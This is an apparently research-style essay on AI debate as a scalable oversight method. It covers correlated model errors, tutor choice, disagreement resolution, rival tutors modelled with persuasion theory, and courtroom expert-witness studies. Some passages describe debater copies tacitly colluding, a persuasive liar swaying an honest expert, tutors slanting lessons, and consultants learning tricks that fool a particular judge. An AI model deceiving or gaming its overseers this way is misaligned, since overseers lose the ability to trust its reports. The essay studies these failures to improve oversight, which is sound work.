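Suppose that the tutor and a debater each misteach a concept 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both will misteach it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If two models each have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.6, this comes to 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09 = 0.064, or 6.4%. Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, not a CAPA score.

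| Outcome in 1,000 disputes | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both teach the concept correctly | 810 | 864 |
| One of them misteaches it | 180 | 72 |
| Both misteach it | 10 | 64 |

Neither model has become less accurate, but when the tutor is wrong, the debater is now wrong too 64% of the time instead of 10%, so cases where both are wrong are more than six times as common. The judge also sees fewer conflicts between the two accounts, and those conflicts are the only warning a novice gets.

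A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for current models, at least on one kind of task. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on one set of 400 pairs and 0.60 on another 300. Nobody has measured how correlated models' errors are when they teach. Two models that both misteach regression to the mean might also teach it differently, and the judge could notice the discrepancy.

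The correlation was higher still in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), where the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 questions. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and architecture may explain this. But these figures probably overstate how alike the models are, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data.

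Adding more models doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. By the standard formula, n models with an average correlation of ρ between them are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent votes. The average correlation here was 0.391, which gives about 2.2 votes. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

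By the same formula, a tutor and two debaters with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.4 independent opinions (3 ÷ 2.2). So when opposing debaters accept the same definition of regression to the mean, their agreement is good evidence that the definition favours neither side, but much weaker evidence that it is correct.

### Which model should be the tutor?

The easiest choice is another copy of the debaters' model. Because it has the same training, it can teach any concept they use, but it also has the same blind spots, and the worry about copies cooperating fully applies to it. Retraining the model from a different random starting point doesn't help much. When Hossain and colleagues trained two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their starting point, the correlation between the versions' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models in that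 experiment.

A different model from the same developer might have different strengths, but it will probably share much of the training data and the developer's idea of a good answer. If the worry is tacit cooperation, those similarities matter more than whether the tutor and the debaters are separate models.

Using a tutor from a different developer gives some protection against collusion and shared aims, because a different company chose its training and can control its access to the debate. But it may do little about correlated errors. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors correlated at 0.42 between models from different developers and 0.40 between models from the same developer. The comparison is rough because the second figure comes only from Google's models. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were more likely to give the same wrong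 answer, but only by about 2 to 7 percentage points on the two leaderboards. They also found two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed.

An older model is easier to trust because people have studied it for longer and it may be too weak to plan a deception. Its errors may also be more independent of the debaters' errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of five small open-weight models. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, compared with an average of 89% for the six leading models.

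We can use these figures to estimate how often the tutor and debater would both be wrong, by adjusting the earlier formula for unequal error rates and treating a wrong choice between two responses as a stand-in for a mistaught concept. The result is about 5.3% for a leading tutor from another developer and a leading debater, and about 4.8% for a small tutor and a leading debater. The small tutor's extra mistakes cancel almost all the benefit of its greater independence. The small tutor would also be wrong in 34% of lessons instead of 11%, and the judge would face conflicting accounts about 35% of the time instead of 11%, with no way to tell who was right.

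Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one when the two were 400 points apart on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. At that gap, the stronger model should win about 10 contests out of 11. The estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate and 9.4% to 13.5% in three other games. The weaker model in their debates was the judge, not a tutor, so the result shows only that oversight withstood a gap in ability better in debate than in the other games.

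Whether an older tutor knows enough depends on the concept. Regression to the mean has been in statistics textbooks for decades, and a fairly old model can explain it well. For such concepts, the judge can have a more trustworthy tutor with almost no loss in teaching quality. An older model would be useless for a concept that the debaters worked out themselves, or one that became known only after the model's training ended. A capable model from another developer is then the better choice, provided that the debaters can challenge its lesson.

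The older model could still check the newer one's lesson. When Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to the six leading ones, the number of effectively independent votes rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But three of the leading models did better on their own, at 93.3%. An older checker is therefore more useful for flagging passages to recheck than for overruling the tutor.

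### Letting the experts concede

If rivalry between the debaters can't correct errors they share, having them work together might be better. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a method in which two expert models try to find the right answer jointly. In each round, both read the other's argument and look for the crux, the premise or step that their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and then a judge reads the exchange and decides.

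The judges were two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, both much weaker than the experts. On difficult questions from science and other specialist subjects, they were right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after a debate, 57.0% after double consultancy (in which the experts argued separately) and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate was largest for the weakest judges, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

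The researchers used only the 620 cases in which the experts initially disagreed and one of them was right. This left out every question that both experts got wrong from the start, so the experiment can't show how well the method works when experts make the correlated errors that matter most here. In the remaining cases, the stronger expert in each pair was right 64.6% of the time on average, so a judge who always sided with it would have done better than one who used any of the methods.

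Jiang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a smaller sample in which each expert was right about half the time. Accuracy averaged about 59% with disagreement resolution and 42% with debate across the 12 combinations of experts, judges and question sets. So the advantage of disagreement resolution over debate doesn't depend on one expert being stronger.

Disagreement resolution depends on the experts being honest. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable if they don't. But disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable. In a debate, an honest expert keeps arguing whatever the other side says. If it is free to concede, a persuasive liar can change its mind, and the judge then loses the only opponent who might have exposed the lie.

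Honest experts can also agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Since more than a third of the verdicts were wrong, nearly all of the judge's mistakes must have come from agreement traps.

For teaching, a narrower use of the method seems safer. The two debaters in the reading dispute could explain regression to the mean together, agree that the expected gain is (1 − r) × 20 points, and identify the value of r as the crux. They would then go back to arguing against each other over that value. The judge should also see any disagreement they had about the concept before one of them conceded, because the one who conceded may have been right.

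## What happens when each side has its own tutor?

Rival tutors teach the judge how to read the evidence and leave the arguing to the debaters. But each tutor is rewarded when its side wins, so it has the same incentive as a debater. It is much like an expert witness hired by one side in a trial.

Rival tutors can each give a full lesson, which debaters limited to short statements can't. Each tutor can also correct a skew that a lone tutor might never notice. If every example used r = 0.5, the programme's tutor would object and offer one with r = 0.9.

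The drawback is that the judge hears conflicting accounts from two teachers who each have a stake in the outcome, and may know too little to choose between them. There is no direct experiment on rival tutors, so the best guides are economic theory about competing persuaders and a few studies of judges who heard both sides of a question.

### Persuading people with an interpretation

A persuader can change someone's mind without adding or hiding any facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) analyses persuaders who only offer a way to interpret facts the audience already has. For example, an estate agent might tell buyers that local prices are high because of the schools.

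Their main example is an investor deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth company. The first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. Before seeing this record, the investor thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the same rate applied to all five companies, the investor should put the chance of another success at 57%. A persuader who wants the money argues that something changed after the two failures, so only the last three companies count. That would make the chance 80%.

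Even if the rate never changed and the persuader is wrong, the persuader's reading gives this exact sequence of failures and successes a probability of 8.3%, against 1.7% for the true reading. An investor who adopts whichever reading makes the known facts most probable will therefore adopt the wrong one. The persuader has this advantage because they saw the record before choosing where to say the rate changed.

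Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people don't come up with their own interpretations and can only compare the ones they hear, by how well each fits the facts and their existing beliefs. They also assume that people don't take the persuader's motives into account. The first assumption fairly describes a judge with a concept gap, who can't think of regression to the mean without help but can notice that an explanation seems to fit.

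Even this audience won't believe everything. Nobody could persuade you that a basketball player is the next LeBron James because he made one free throw. If a free throw really singled out such players, almost nobody would ever make one. More generally, the further an interpretation moves people's beliefs, the worse it can fit the facts. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that

best possible fit = 1 ÷ movement,

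where fit is the probability that the interpretation gives to the observed facts, and movement is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any possibility. An interpretation that takes a belief from 20% to 50% multiplies it by 2.5, so it can give the facts a probability of at most 40%. If the audience already has an explanation that does better than 40%, the persuader fails.

### Two lessons about the same 12 points

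The same reasoning applies to the pupils who started 20 points below average and gained 12. Suppose the programme added either 10 points or nothing, and the judge considers these equally likely. Suppose also that a group's actual gain is normally distributed around its expected gain, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

The programme's tutor builds its lesson around r = 0.9 and the sceptic's tutor around r = 0.5. Each time, the judge applies the lesson's value to these pupils. With r = 0.9, the pupils should gain 2 points if the programme did nothing and 12 if it worked. With r = 0.5, they should gain 10 points if it did nothing and 20 if it worked.

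To compare these predictions with the observed 12, the judge can score each one by its relative likelihood,

exp(−miss² ÷ (2 × 4²)),

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls toward 0 as the miss grows. With r = 0.9, the prediction that the programme worked misses by 0 points and scores 1, while the prediction that it did nothing misses by 10 and scores 0.04. The judge should then be 1 ÷ 1.04, or about 96%, sure that the programme worked. With r = 0.5, the misses are 8 and 2 points and the scores are 0.14 and 0.88, so the judge should be only 13% sure.

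The fit of each lesson is the average of its two scores, because the judge started out giving the two possibilities equal weight.

| r in the lesson | Expected gain if the programme did nothing | Expected gain if it added 10 points | Fit with the observed 12 | Belief that the programme worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 12 | 0.52 | 96% |
| 0.7 | 6 | 16 | 0.47 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 0.51 | 13% |

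The rival lessons lead to opposite verdicts and fit the evidence almost equally well, so the judge can't use the pupils' gain to decide which tutor to believe. A judge who starts out 50% sure that the programme worked, and gives the two lessons equal weight at that point, ends up 55% sure after applying probability theory correctly.

A judge who picks the lesson with the better fit will be 96% sure, because 0.522 is slightly more than 0.509. The sceptic's tutor could reverse the verdict by changing one example from r = 0.5 to r = 0.45, a difference too small for a beginner to think about. The fit of its lesson would rise to 0.524, and the judge would be 8% sure.

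Many people seem to choose this way. In *Weighting Competing Models*, Aina and Schneider (2026) ran experiments in which participants had several possible explanations of how some data arose. The most common rule was to give full weight to the explanation that fitted best. Some participants gave weight to more than one, as they should, but often with a systematic bias. These biases frequently made people more certain no matter what data they saw, which can't happen to someone who reasons correctly.

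If the true correlation is 0.7, as in the middle row of the table, the judge should be 65% sure that the programme worked. But the true value fits the observed gain worse than either slanted one, so a judge who heard all three lessons and picked the best fit would reject the accurate lesson. A slanted lesson can also lead to the right verdict by luck, as r = 0.9 would if the programme did add 10 points. As Holland and colleagues argue in general terms, a correct verdict doesn't guarantee that the framing was neutral.

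It is also optimistic to assume that the judge starts with equal beliefs, since a judge who has never heard of regression to the mean is inclined to credit the programme. If the judge starts 80% sure that the programme worked, the fit of the r = 0.9 lesson rises to 0.81 and the fit of the r = 0.5 lesson falls to 0.28. This judge will find the programme's tutor much more convincing, mainly because its lesson supports what the judge already believed.

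### How rivalry can cancel the evidence

So far the tutors have disagreed only about r. If they may teach anything the judge is willing to consider, the losing side can do better. Suppose the sceptic's tutor teaches that r is 0.4, so the pupils would gain 12 points without help, and that the retest has too few hard questions for a better-taught group to score higher. The pupils should then gain about 12 points whether or not the programme worked. This account scores 1, a perfect fit, compared with 0.52 for the lesson that r is 0.9, and it leaves the judge at 50%.

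The programme's tutor can't answer with a better-fitting lesson, because none exists. If the sceptic were winning, the programme's tutor could use the same move. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that when the persuaders want to push beliefs in opposite directions and the audience will consider any interpretation, the only stable outcome is that the evidence changes no one's beliefs. When the audience will consider only some interpretations, rivalry can still pull beliefs part of the way back to where they started.

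They apply this to a jury. If the evidence is entirely open to interpretation and both sides have skilled lawyers, the jurors reach the same verdict they would have reached without the evidence. Evidence that allows only one reading, such as blood on the defendant's hands at the scene, still affects the verdict.

This might explain why people's opinions often seem stubborn even though a single persuasive conversation can move them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also say their result broadly agrees with research on political framing, citing Busby, Flynn and Druckman (2018), in which equally strong competing frames "cancel out". That may be tolerable in politics, where people can fall back on their own values, but a judge who falls back on an untrained hunch about test scores will decide the case without the knowledge it requires.

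Adding persuaders doesn't reliably help. In this theory, a correct belief that is stable with a few persuaders can become unstable when others join, because a newcomer may offer a wrong account that fits better.

How an honest teacher competes also matters. In the entrepreneur example, a persuader facing an opponent who always gives the true reading can make the investor 99% sure of success, provided the investor will consider any interpretation. The persuader can reach only 76% against an opponent who wants the investor to reach the correct estimate but will teach any reading that leads there. That opponent uses a false reading that fits the record 29 times better than the true one.

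This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to train honest tutors through competition. A tutor on the right side of a dispute might learn to present noisy evidence as clear-cut, because if it admitted that chance plays a large part, a rival could persuade the judge with a simpler story. The judge would then reach the right verdict but learn something false about test scores.

Warning the judge that both tutors have an interest in the outcome may not fully protect it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider an audience that demands a closer fit to the evidence from persuaders whose interests differ from its own. They find that this tends to make people less responsive to all evidence and still leaves room for misleading accounts.

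### When rivals bring out more facts

Competition looks better when persuaders decide which facts to reveal and the audience understands what the facts mean. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, study several senders who each choose what information to communicate. In general, competition can lead senders to reveal more or less. But if each sender can, roughly speaking, add any available information that the others leave out, competing senders always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded, whatever each of them wants.

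The value of r for this test is that kind of information. If both tutors can look it up in the test's manual, whichever side it favours has a reason to tell the judge, and the other side can't keep it hidden. If only the programme's tutor has the manual and it gives r as 0.5, that tutor can stay silent, and the sceptic's tutor can't tell the judge the value. So the organiser should give both tutors the same documents and the same chance to ask for new measurements.

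*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) tested part of this theory in an experiment. In one version, a single sender chose how much to reveal, and in the other, two competing senders revealed information publicly, one after the other. The two senders together revealed more than the single sender.

Whether rival tutors help therefore depends on what they disagree about. Two tutors searching for the true value of r help a judge who knows what r means, because each will report what the other would rather leave out. But if the judge doesn't know what r means, they might misread the figure even after both tutors have confirmed it. The tutors would then compete over how to explain it, and the more accurate explanation might not win.

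### A difference the judge can check

The two lessons in the reading dispute differ only in the value of r. Under the assumptions used for the table, that value alone determines the judge's belief. The odds that the programme worked are

exp(12.5 × (r − 0.65)).

The odds are even when r is 0.65, and each increase of 0.1 in r multiplies them by about 3.5. The judge can therefore ask whether r for this test is above or below 0.65 instead of asking which tutor sounds more convincing.

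The judge can't work that out from the pupils' own results. Suppose the school runs the programme on 16 times as many pupils and the average gain is still 12. If the random variation comes from chance differences between pupils, it would fall from 4 points to 1. The judge should then be practically certain that the programme worked if r = 0.9, but practically certain that it did nothing if r = 0.4. Both values fit the results equally well, so the extra data would only make the two sides' conclusions more extreme.

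Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove a general version of this. Persuaders gain freedom as the amount of data open to interpretation grows, but they have none once there is enough data with only one accepted interpretation.

Measuring r requires giving the two tests to a broad sample of ordinary pupils who get no special help in between. With 100 pupils, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.85 to 0.93 for a measured correlation of 0.9, and about 0.34 to 0.63 for a measured correlation of 0.5. Either result would show whether the true value is above or below 0.65.

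A result of 0.7 would be harder to use, because its interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.79 and the judge's belief in the programme could be anywhere from 29% to 85%. With 1,000 pupils, the interval would narrow to between 0.67 and 0.73, and the belief to between 55% and 73%. The judge would then have good reason to lean toward the programme but should not be confident in it.

Both tutors would have to accept the measurement in advance. Otherwise, the losing side's tutor could teach the judge that the sample was unsuitable, and the measurement would become open to interpretation. Some objections to the sample would be sound. For example, a sample of only weak readers would usually give a lower correlation than the whole school, which would favour the sceptic.

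Judges can probably make good use of a clear contradiction. In *Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025), people made decisions using conflicting accounts of how several variables were related. Many readily worked out which correlations each account predicted and rejected the accounts that contradicted the data. They did well because the task required qualitative inference.

At first, the judge in the reading dispute has to compare a fit of 0.52 with one of 0.51. The tutors could simplify the question by predicting how much pupils gain without help. For pupils who start equally far behind, the programme's tutor would have to predict about 2 points and the sceptic's tutor about 10. When the test publisher's records show a gain of 9, a judge can see without statistics that they count against the lesson from the programme's tutor.

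An organiser could build this into the rules by making each tutor name an observation that would count against its own lesson. If a tutor named nothing, or offered an account like the one about the easy retest, the judge would at least learn that its lesson can't help them decide. But rival accounts of a concept don't always lead to different predictions that the judge could check. Two tutors might agree on every number and still disagree over whether a statistical pattern counts as "unfair". Their lessons would show the judge that the word has two meanings, but not which one to use.

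### Both cases side by side

Experiments on double consultancy come closest to rival tutors, because neither side answers the other. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared it with debate and two simpler methods in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The questions were about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and the judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts.

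| Method | What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case in a separate session, with the two ratings averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, after each side had seen the other's opening | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, beat it by 7. Verdicts were also as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters didn't refute each other well or the judge didn't benefit when they did.

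This suggests that rival tutors could be useful even if they never argue, since much of the benefit seems to come from seeing two cases together. Double consultancy even did better than debate on the difficult questions that Jiang and colleagues studied. But the consultants in Arnesen and colleagues' study mostly supplied quotations from a hidden story. When the text supports only one side, the judge can often tell from the quotations alone. Two lessons on an unfamiliar concept may instead look equally well supported, as the lessons with r = 0.9 and r = 0.5 do.

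As training made the debaters better at winning, the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, but no form of consultancy produced a similar gain. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that change was barely significant, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first.

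The researchers then showed the same arguments to another judge, GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained. The debaters that did well with the original judge also did well with the new one, with a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that some of them had learned tricks that worked specifically on the original judge.

All the consultants had trained alone, including those whose cases the judge later read in pairs. So if a developer trains each tutor separately and brings them together only for the real dispute, both might learn to impress the judge without informing it. Training the tutors with both lessons in front of the judge should give each one more reason to supply evidence, because a lesson that lacks evidence looks worse next to one that has it.

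Human judges seem to gain something from seeing both sides, but less than one might hope. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer four questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question a language model, which they knew was right most of the time. Before doing so, half of them read two arguments that a model had written, one for each possible answer.

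The model alone was right on three of every four questions. After talking to it, people who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who had not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to how much people's accuracy improved.

Reading both sides' arguments made people less deferential to the model. On average, talking to the model multiplied the odds people gave its preferred answer by about 5 if they hadn't read the arguments, and by about 3 if they had. In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. But being less deferential helps only when the model is wrong, and it was right three times out of four.

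Reading both sides also made people's probability estimates worse. Recchia and colleagues scored the final estimates with the Brier score, which measures how far the estimates are from the truth, so lower is better. The average was 0.376 for people who had read both arguments and 0.329 for those who hadn't. An organiser who uses rival tutors shouldn't assume that a judge who has heard both will know how confident to be.

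The people in the study read arguments for particular answers, whereas a tutor would explain an idea and leave the answer to the judge. The study also doesn't separate the effect of reading opposing views from the effect of having more to read before the conversation.

### Who speaks first, and to whom

If one tutor teaches before the other, the first lesson may shape how the judge understands the second. Schwartzstein and Sunderam extend their jury example to lawyers who speak in turn. The jury initially favours acquittal, but the prosecutor speaks first, and the jurors absorb the prosecutor's account of the evidence into their beliefs before the defence replies. In some cases, the defence then cannot prevent a conviction, however it reinterprets the evidence. This advantage depends on the jurors having time to absorb the first account before they hear the second, so the organiser could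 reduce it by giving the judge both lessons together.

If there is more than one judge, each rival tutor should also give them all the same lesson. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader can sometimes win over two people with different starting beliefs by telling each something different in private, when no single public message would persuade both. In one of their examples, the message that persuades an optimistic investor to buy a fund makes a more cautious one decide against it. A tutor teaching in private could use r = 0.9 with one judge and a different story with another. If it has to teach all the judges together while its rival listens, it has to give them one account, which the rival can test.

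## What have courts found when they choose who explains the science?

Jurors often have to decide disputes that depend on ideas they never learned, such as how much to trust a psychological test. Courts have therefore had to choose who explains those ideas, and psychologists have tested several of the options on mock jurors. The experts in these experiments usually support one side's conclusion as well as explaining the science, so the results are only a rough guide to the effect a tutor would have.

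### Four ways to bring in an expert

In American trials, each side normally hires its own experts, and the other side's lawyers cross-examine them. According to *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court*, a party that dislikes one expert's opinion can find another, usually without the opponent or the jury knowing about the first. If each honest expert has a 30% chance of supporting a claim, a party that consults five of them has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of finding at least one who does. A rival tutor could similarly draft a hundred lessons and submit the one most favourable to its side.

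US federal judges can also appoint experts themselves. According to CustomsMobile's *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, the judge may ask the parties for nominations and may choose an expert they agree on or somebody else. The expert must report any findings to both parties, and either party may cross-examine the expert. According to Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the judge may let the jury know who appointed the expert, and the parties may still call their own experts. The drafters' notes to *Rule 706* describe concerns about parties who shop for experts and experts who will say anything for money.

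Judges seldom use their power to appoint an expert. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, began a study of the rule after a member of its board asked why appointments were so rare. Sidak (2013), in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, still described such appointments as "rarely employed", although Judge Richard Posner had recently appointed him under the rule. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* generally forbids judges to choose their own expert on a question that a jury will decide.

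In patent cases, the judge has to decide what the words of a patent mean, often before the trial, and may first ask each side for a technology tutorial. A lawyer or expert usually explains the technology with slides or a video. Judges often tell the parties to leave out their arguments, but by then both sides know which explanation would help them.

Australian courts use concurrent evidence, or "hot-tubbing". The two sides' experts first write a joint report on where they agree and disagree. They then testify together, with the judge leading the discussion, and can question each other directly. Expert Institute's *'Hot-Tubbing' Expert Witnesses* describes hot-tubbing as a method for cases without a jury.

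| Arrangement in court | Who chooses the expert | Who can challenge the explanation | Closest arrangement in AI debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party experts | Each side | The other side's lawyers and experts | Rival tutors |
| Court-appointed expert | The judge | Both sides | A neutral tutor whom the debaters can challenge |
| Technology tutorial | Each side | The judge, and the other side in its own presentation | Rival tutors who teach before the debate |
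| Concurrent evidence | Each side | The other expert and the judge | Rival tutors who first agree on as much as they can |

### Do jurors give a neutral expert more weight?

One fear about court-appointed experts is that jurors will believe whatever they say. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) tested this by showing 686 registered voters a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial. Of these, 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates who did not. In different versions, the expert discussed rape trauma syndrome or a polygraph test, appeared for one side or for the court, and gave a one-sided or a balanced account. A control group saw no expert.

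Jurors gave the court's expert no more weight than a party's expert. But when the expert came from the court, deliberating jurors were less affected by whether the account was one-sided or balanced. They may have relaxed because nobody seemed to be trying to win them over, or they may have found a neutral witness dull. Either explanation counts against a neutral tutor, because a judge who pays less attention to a lesson's content is less likely to notice a slant in it.

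Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, found much more deference. Their mock jurors heard a civil case about a car accident injury, with a medical expert for each side. In some versions, a third, court-appointed expert agreed with the plaintiff or the defendant. Jurors sided with the court's expert unless that expert favoured a corporate defendant.

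The two results may be compatible. Cooper and Hall's jurors had already heard two hired experts contradict each other, and a third expert with no apparent motive gave them an easy way to decide. A neutral tutor who speaks after two debaters have given conflicting explanations would be in the same position. If the tutor also revealed which answer it preferred, the judge would probably adopt that answer. Limits on what a tutor may say therefore matter most when the debaters have already confused the judge.

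A later experiment found little effect of any format. In *Mental state at time of offense in the hot tub* (Krauss, Gongola and colleagues, 2018), 150 people who had reported for jury duty considered an insanity case. Neither court-appointed experts nor concurrent testimony changed the verdicts, and concurrent testimony did not improve comprehension. Jurors' existing attitudes to the insanity defence affected both how well they understood the experts and how they voted. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. If about 50 jurors saw each format, a difference had to be about 26 percentage points, such as 50% against 76%, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

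### Experts who lean toward the side that hired them

Rival tutors would gain from slanting their lessons. Human experts shift toward the side that hires them even when they are supposed to follow fixed scoring rules. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score their risk on two standard scales. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

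Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. At the largest gap, if scores are normally distributed, a random expert from the prosecution group would rate an offender as riskier than a random expert from the defence group about 73% of the time. A tutor choosing its own examples has far more freedom than an expert filling in a standard scale.

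Making the experts work together may not remove this bias. In *Testing the Waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021), clinicians and advanced doctoral students judged whether a defendant was criminally responsible. Some wrote a joint report with an expert for the other side before testifying. Of the 93 people who reviewed the evidence, only 48 stayed until the testimony. Prosecution experts rated the defendant 1.87 standard deviations more responsible than defence experts did, and writing a joint report did not shrink the gap. But the experts had favoured one side from the start, so the gap reflects their earlier attitudes as well as their role.

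A joint report could still help a judge by listing the points in dispute, but it can't be relied on to make either expert fairer.

### More discerning or only more sceptical?

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. The justices expected cross-examination and opposing evidence to protect the jury from any that got through, and AI debate relies on much the same expectation.

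In 2008, Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera used a written trial transcript to test whether an opposing expert helps jurors evaluate research. An expert for the defence presented research that was either sound or flawed. Some jurors read no reply, some read a standard reply from a prosecution expert, and some read a reply that addressed the first expert's methods. The replies made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony, but did not teach them to trust the sound study more than the flawed one. Jurors who read a reply convicted more often, whether the defence's research was sound or flawed and whether or not the reply discussed its methods.

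Levett (2005), in *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science*, reached the same conclusion from three studies with different trial materials. In one of them, Levett tested ways to improve how the opposing expert testified, and thought they might have potential but needed more research.

Whether rival teaching works depends on which of these two effects it has. As an invented example, suppose a judge with only one teacher accepts 70% of lessons, whether sound or flawed. Adding a rival teacher could make the judge more sceptical, so that they accept only 40% of either kind. It could instead make the judge more discerning, so that they accept 80% of sound lessons and 30% of flawed ones. The table counts a decision as right when the judge accepts a sound lesson or rejects a flawed one.

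| Right decisions out of 100 | All lessons flawed | Half flawed | One in five flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 30 | 50 | 62 |
| A rival makes the judge more sceptical | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| A rival makes the judge more discerning | 70 | 75 | 78 |

The first column shows why an experiment that uses only bad science can make an opposing expert look effective. General scepticism doubles the number of right decisions in that column, but it has no effect when half the lessons are flawed and leads to fewer right decisions when most are sound.

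Distrust of both tutors also helps one side more than the other. A judge of the reading programme who trusts neither tutor will fall back on the fact that the pupils had the programme and their scores went up. The programme's tutor could therefore win by making the whole subject look doubtful, without defending any particular value of r, the correlation between the two tests. The prosecution expert in the 2008 experiment had a similar advantage, because general doubt about expert testimony hurt the side relying on it.

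In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera reports that an opposing expert led jurors to question whether other scientists accepted the first expert's research, and so to doubt both experts. A judge who reacted this way to rival tutors would be especially mistaken if the topic were regression to the mean, because the tutors could agree on the theory and differ over one number.

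Opposing experts did help in one experiment that Kovera reviews, a 2015 study she ran with a colleague. The opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the flaws in the other expert's study and show how each one undermined the conclusion. A tutor could do something similar by simulating the two reading tests and letting the judge watch untreated pupils' scores rise.

Cross-examination has a mixed record in the same review. Well-informed questions helped jurors recognise that a study lacked a control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable, meaning that it gave inconsistent results. Judges did no better in that study, and were likely to admit testimony based on an intelligence test whether or not the test was reliable. This is a concern for the reading dispute, because r is a common measure of a test's reliability.

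### Why economists often favour rival parties

Several economic models suggest that a decision-maker can learn more from two biased parties than from one neutral investigator. The models differ in what the parties can hide or fake, and in how much the decision-maker has to know.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) considers parties who can withhold facts but can't fake them. Suppose only the programme's tutor has the manual that gives r for this test. A shrewd judge will take the tutor's silence as a sign that r is low. If r is 0.8, the tutor will then prefer to show the figure, and the same reasoning applies to every value except the lowest, so the judge learns r from a single biased source. This works only if the judge knows that the tutor has the figure and that a high value favours the programme. A judge with a concept gap doesn't know the second.

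Opposed interests can make up for the judge's ignorance. If two tutors with opposed interests both have the manual, one of them will always gain from correcting the judge. Gentzkow and Kamenica say that everything is revealed if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known. Milgrom and Roberts find that sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or even eliminate the judge's need for prior knowledge. When interests are less opposed, competition generally doesn't make up for the judge's lack of knowledge.

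This is a good argument for letting rival tutors supply facts, but it doesn't extend to explanations, which the judge can't look up in a manual.

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof on one side.

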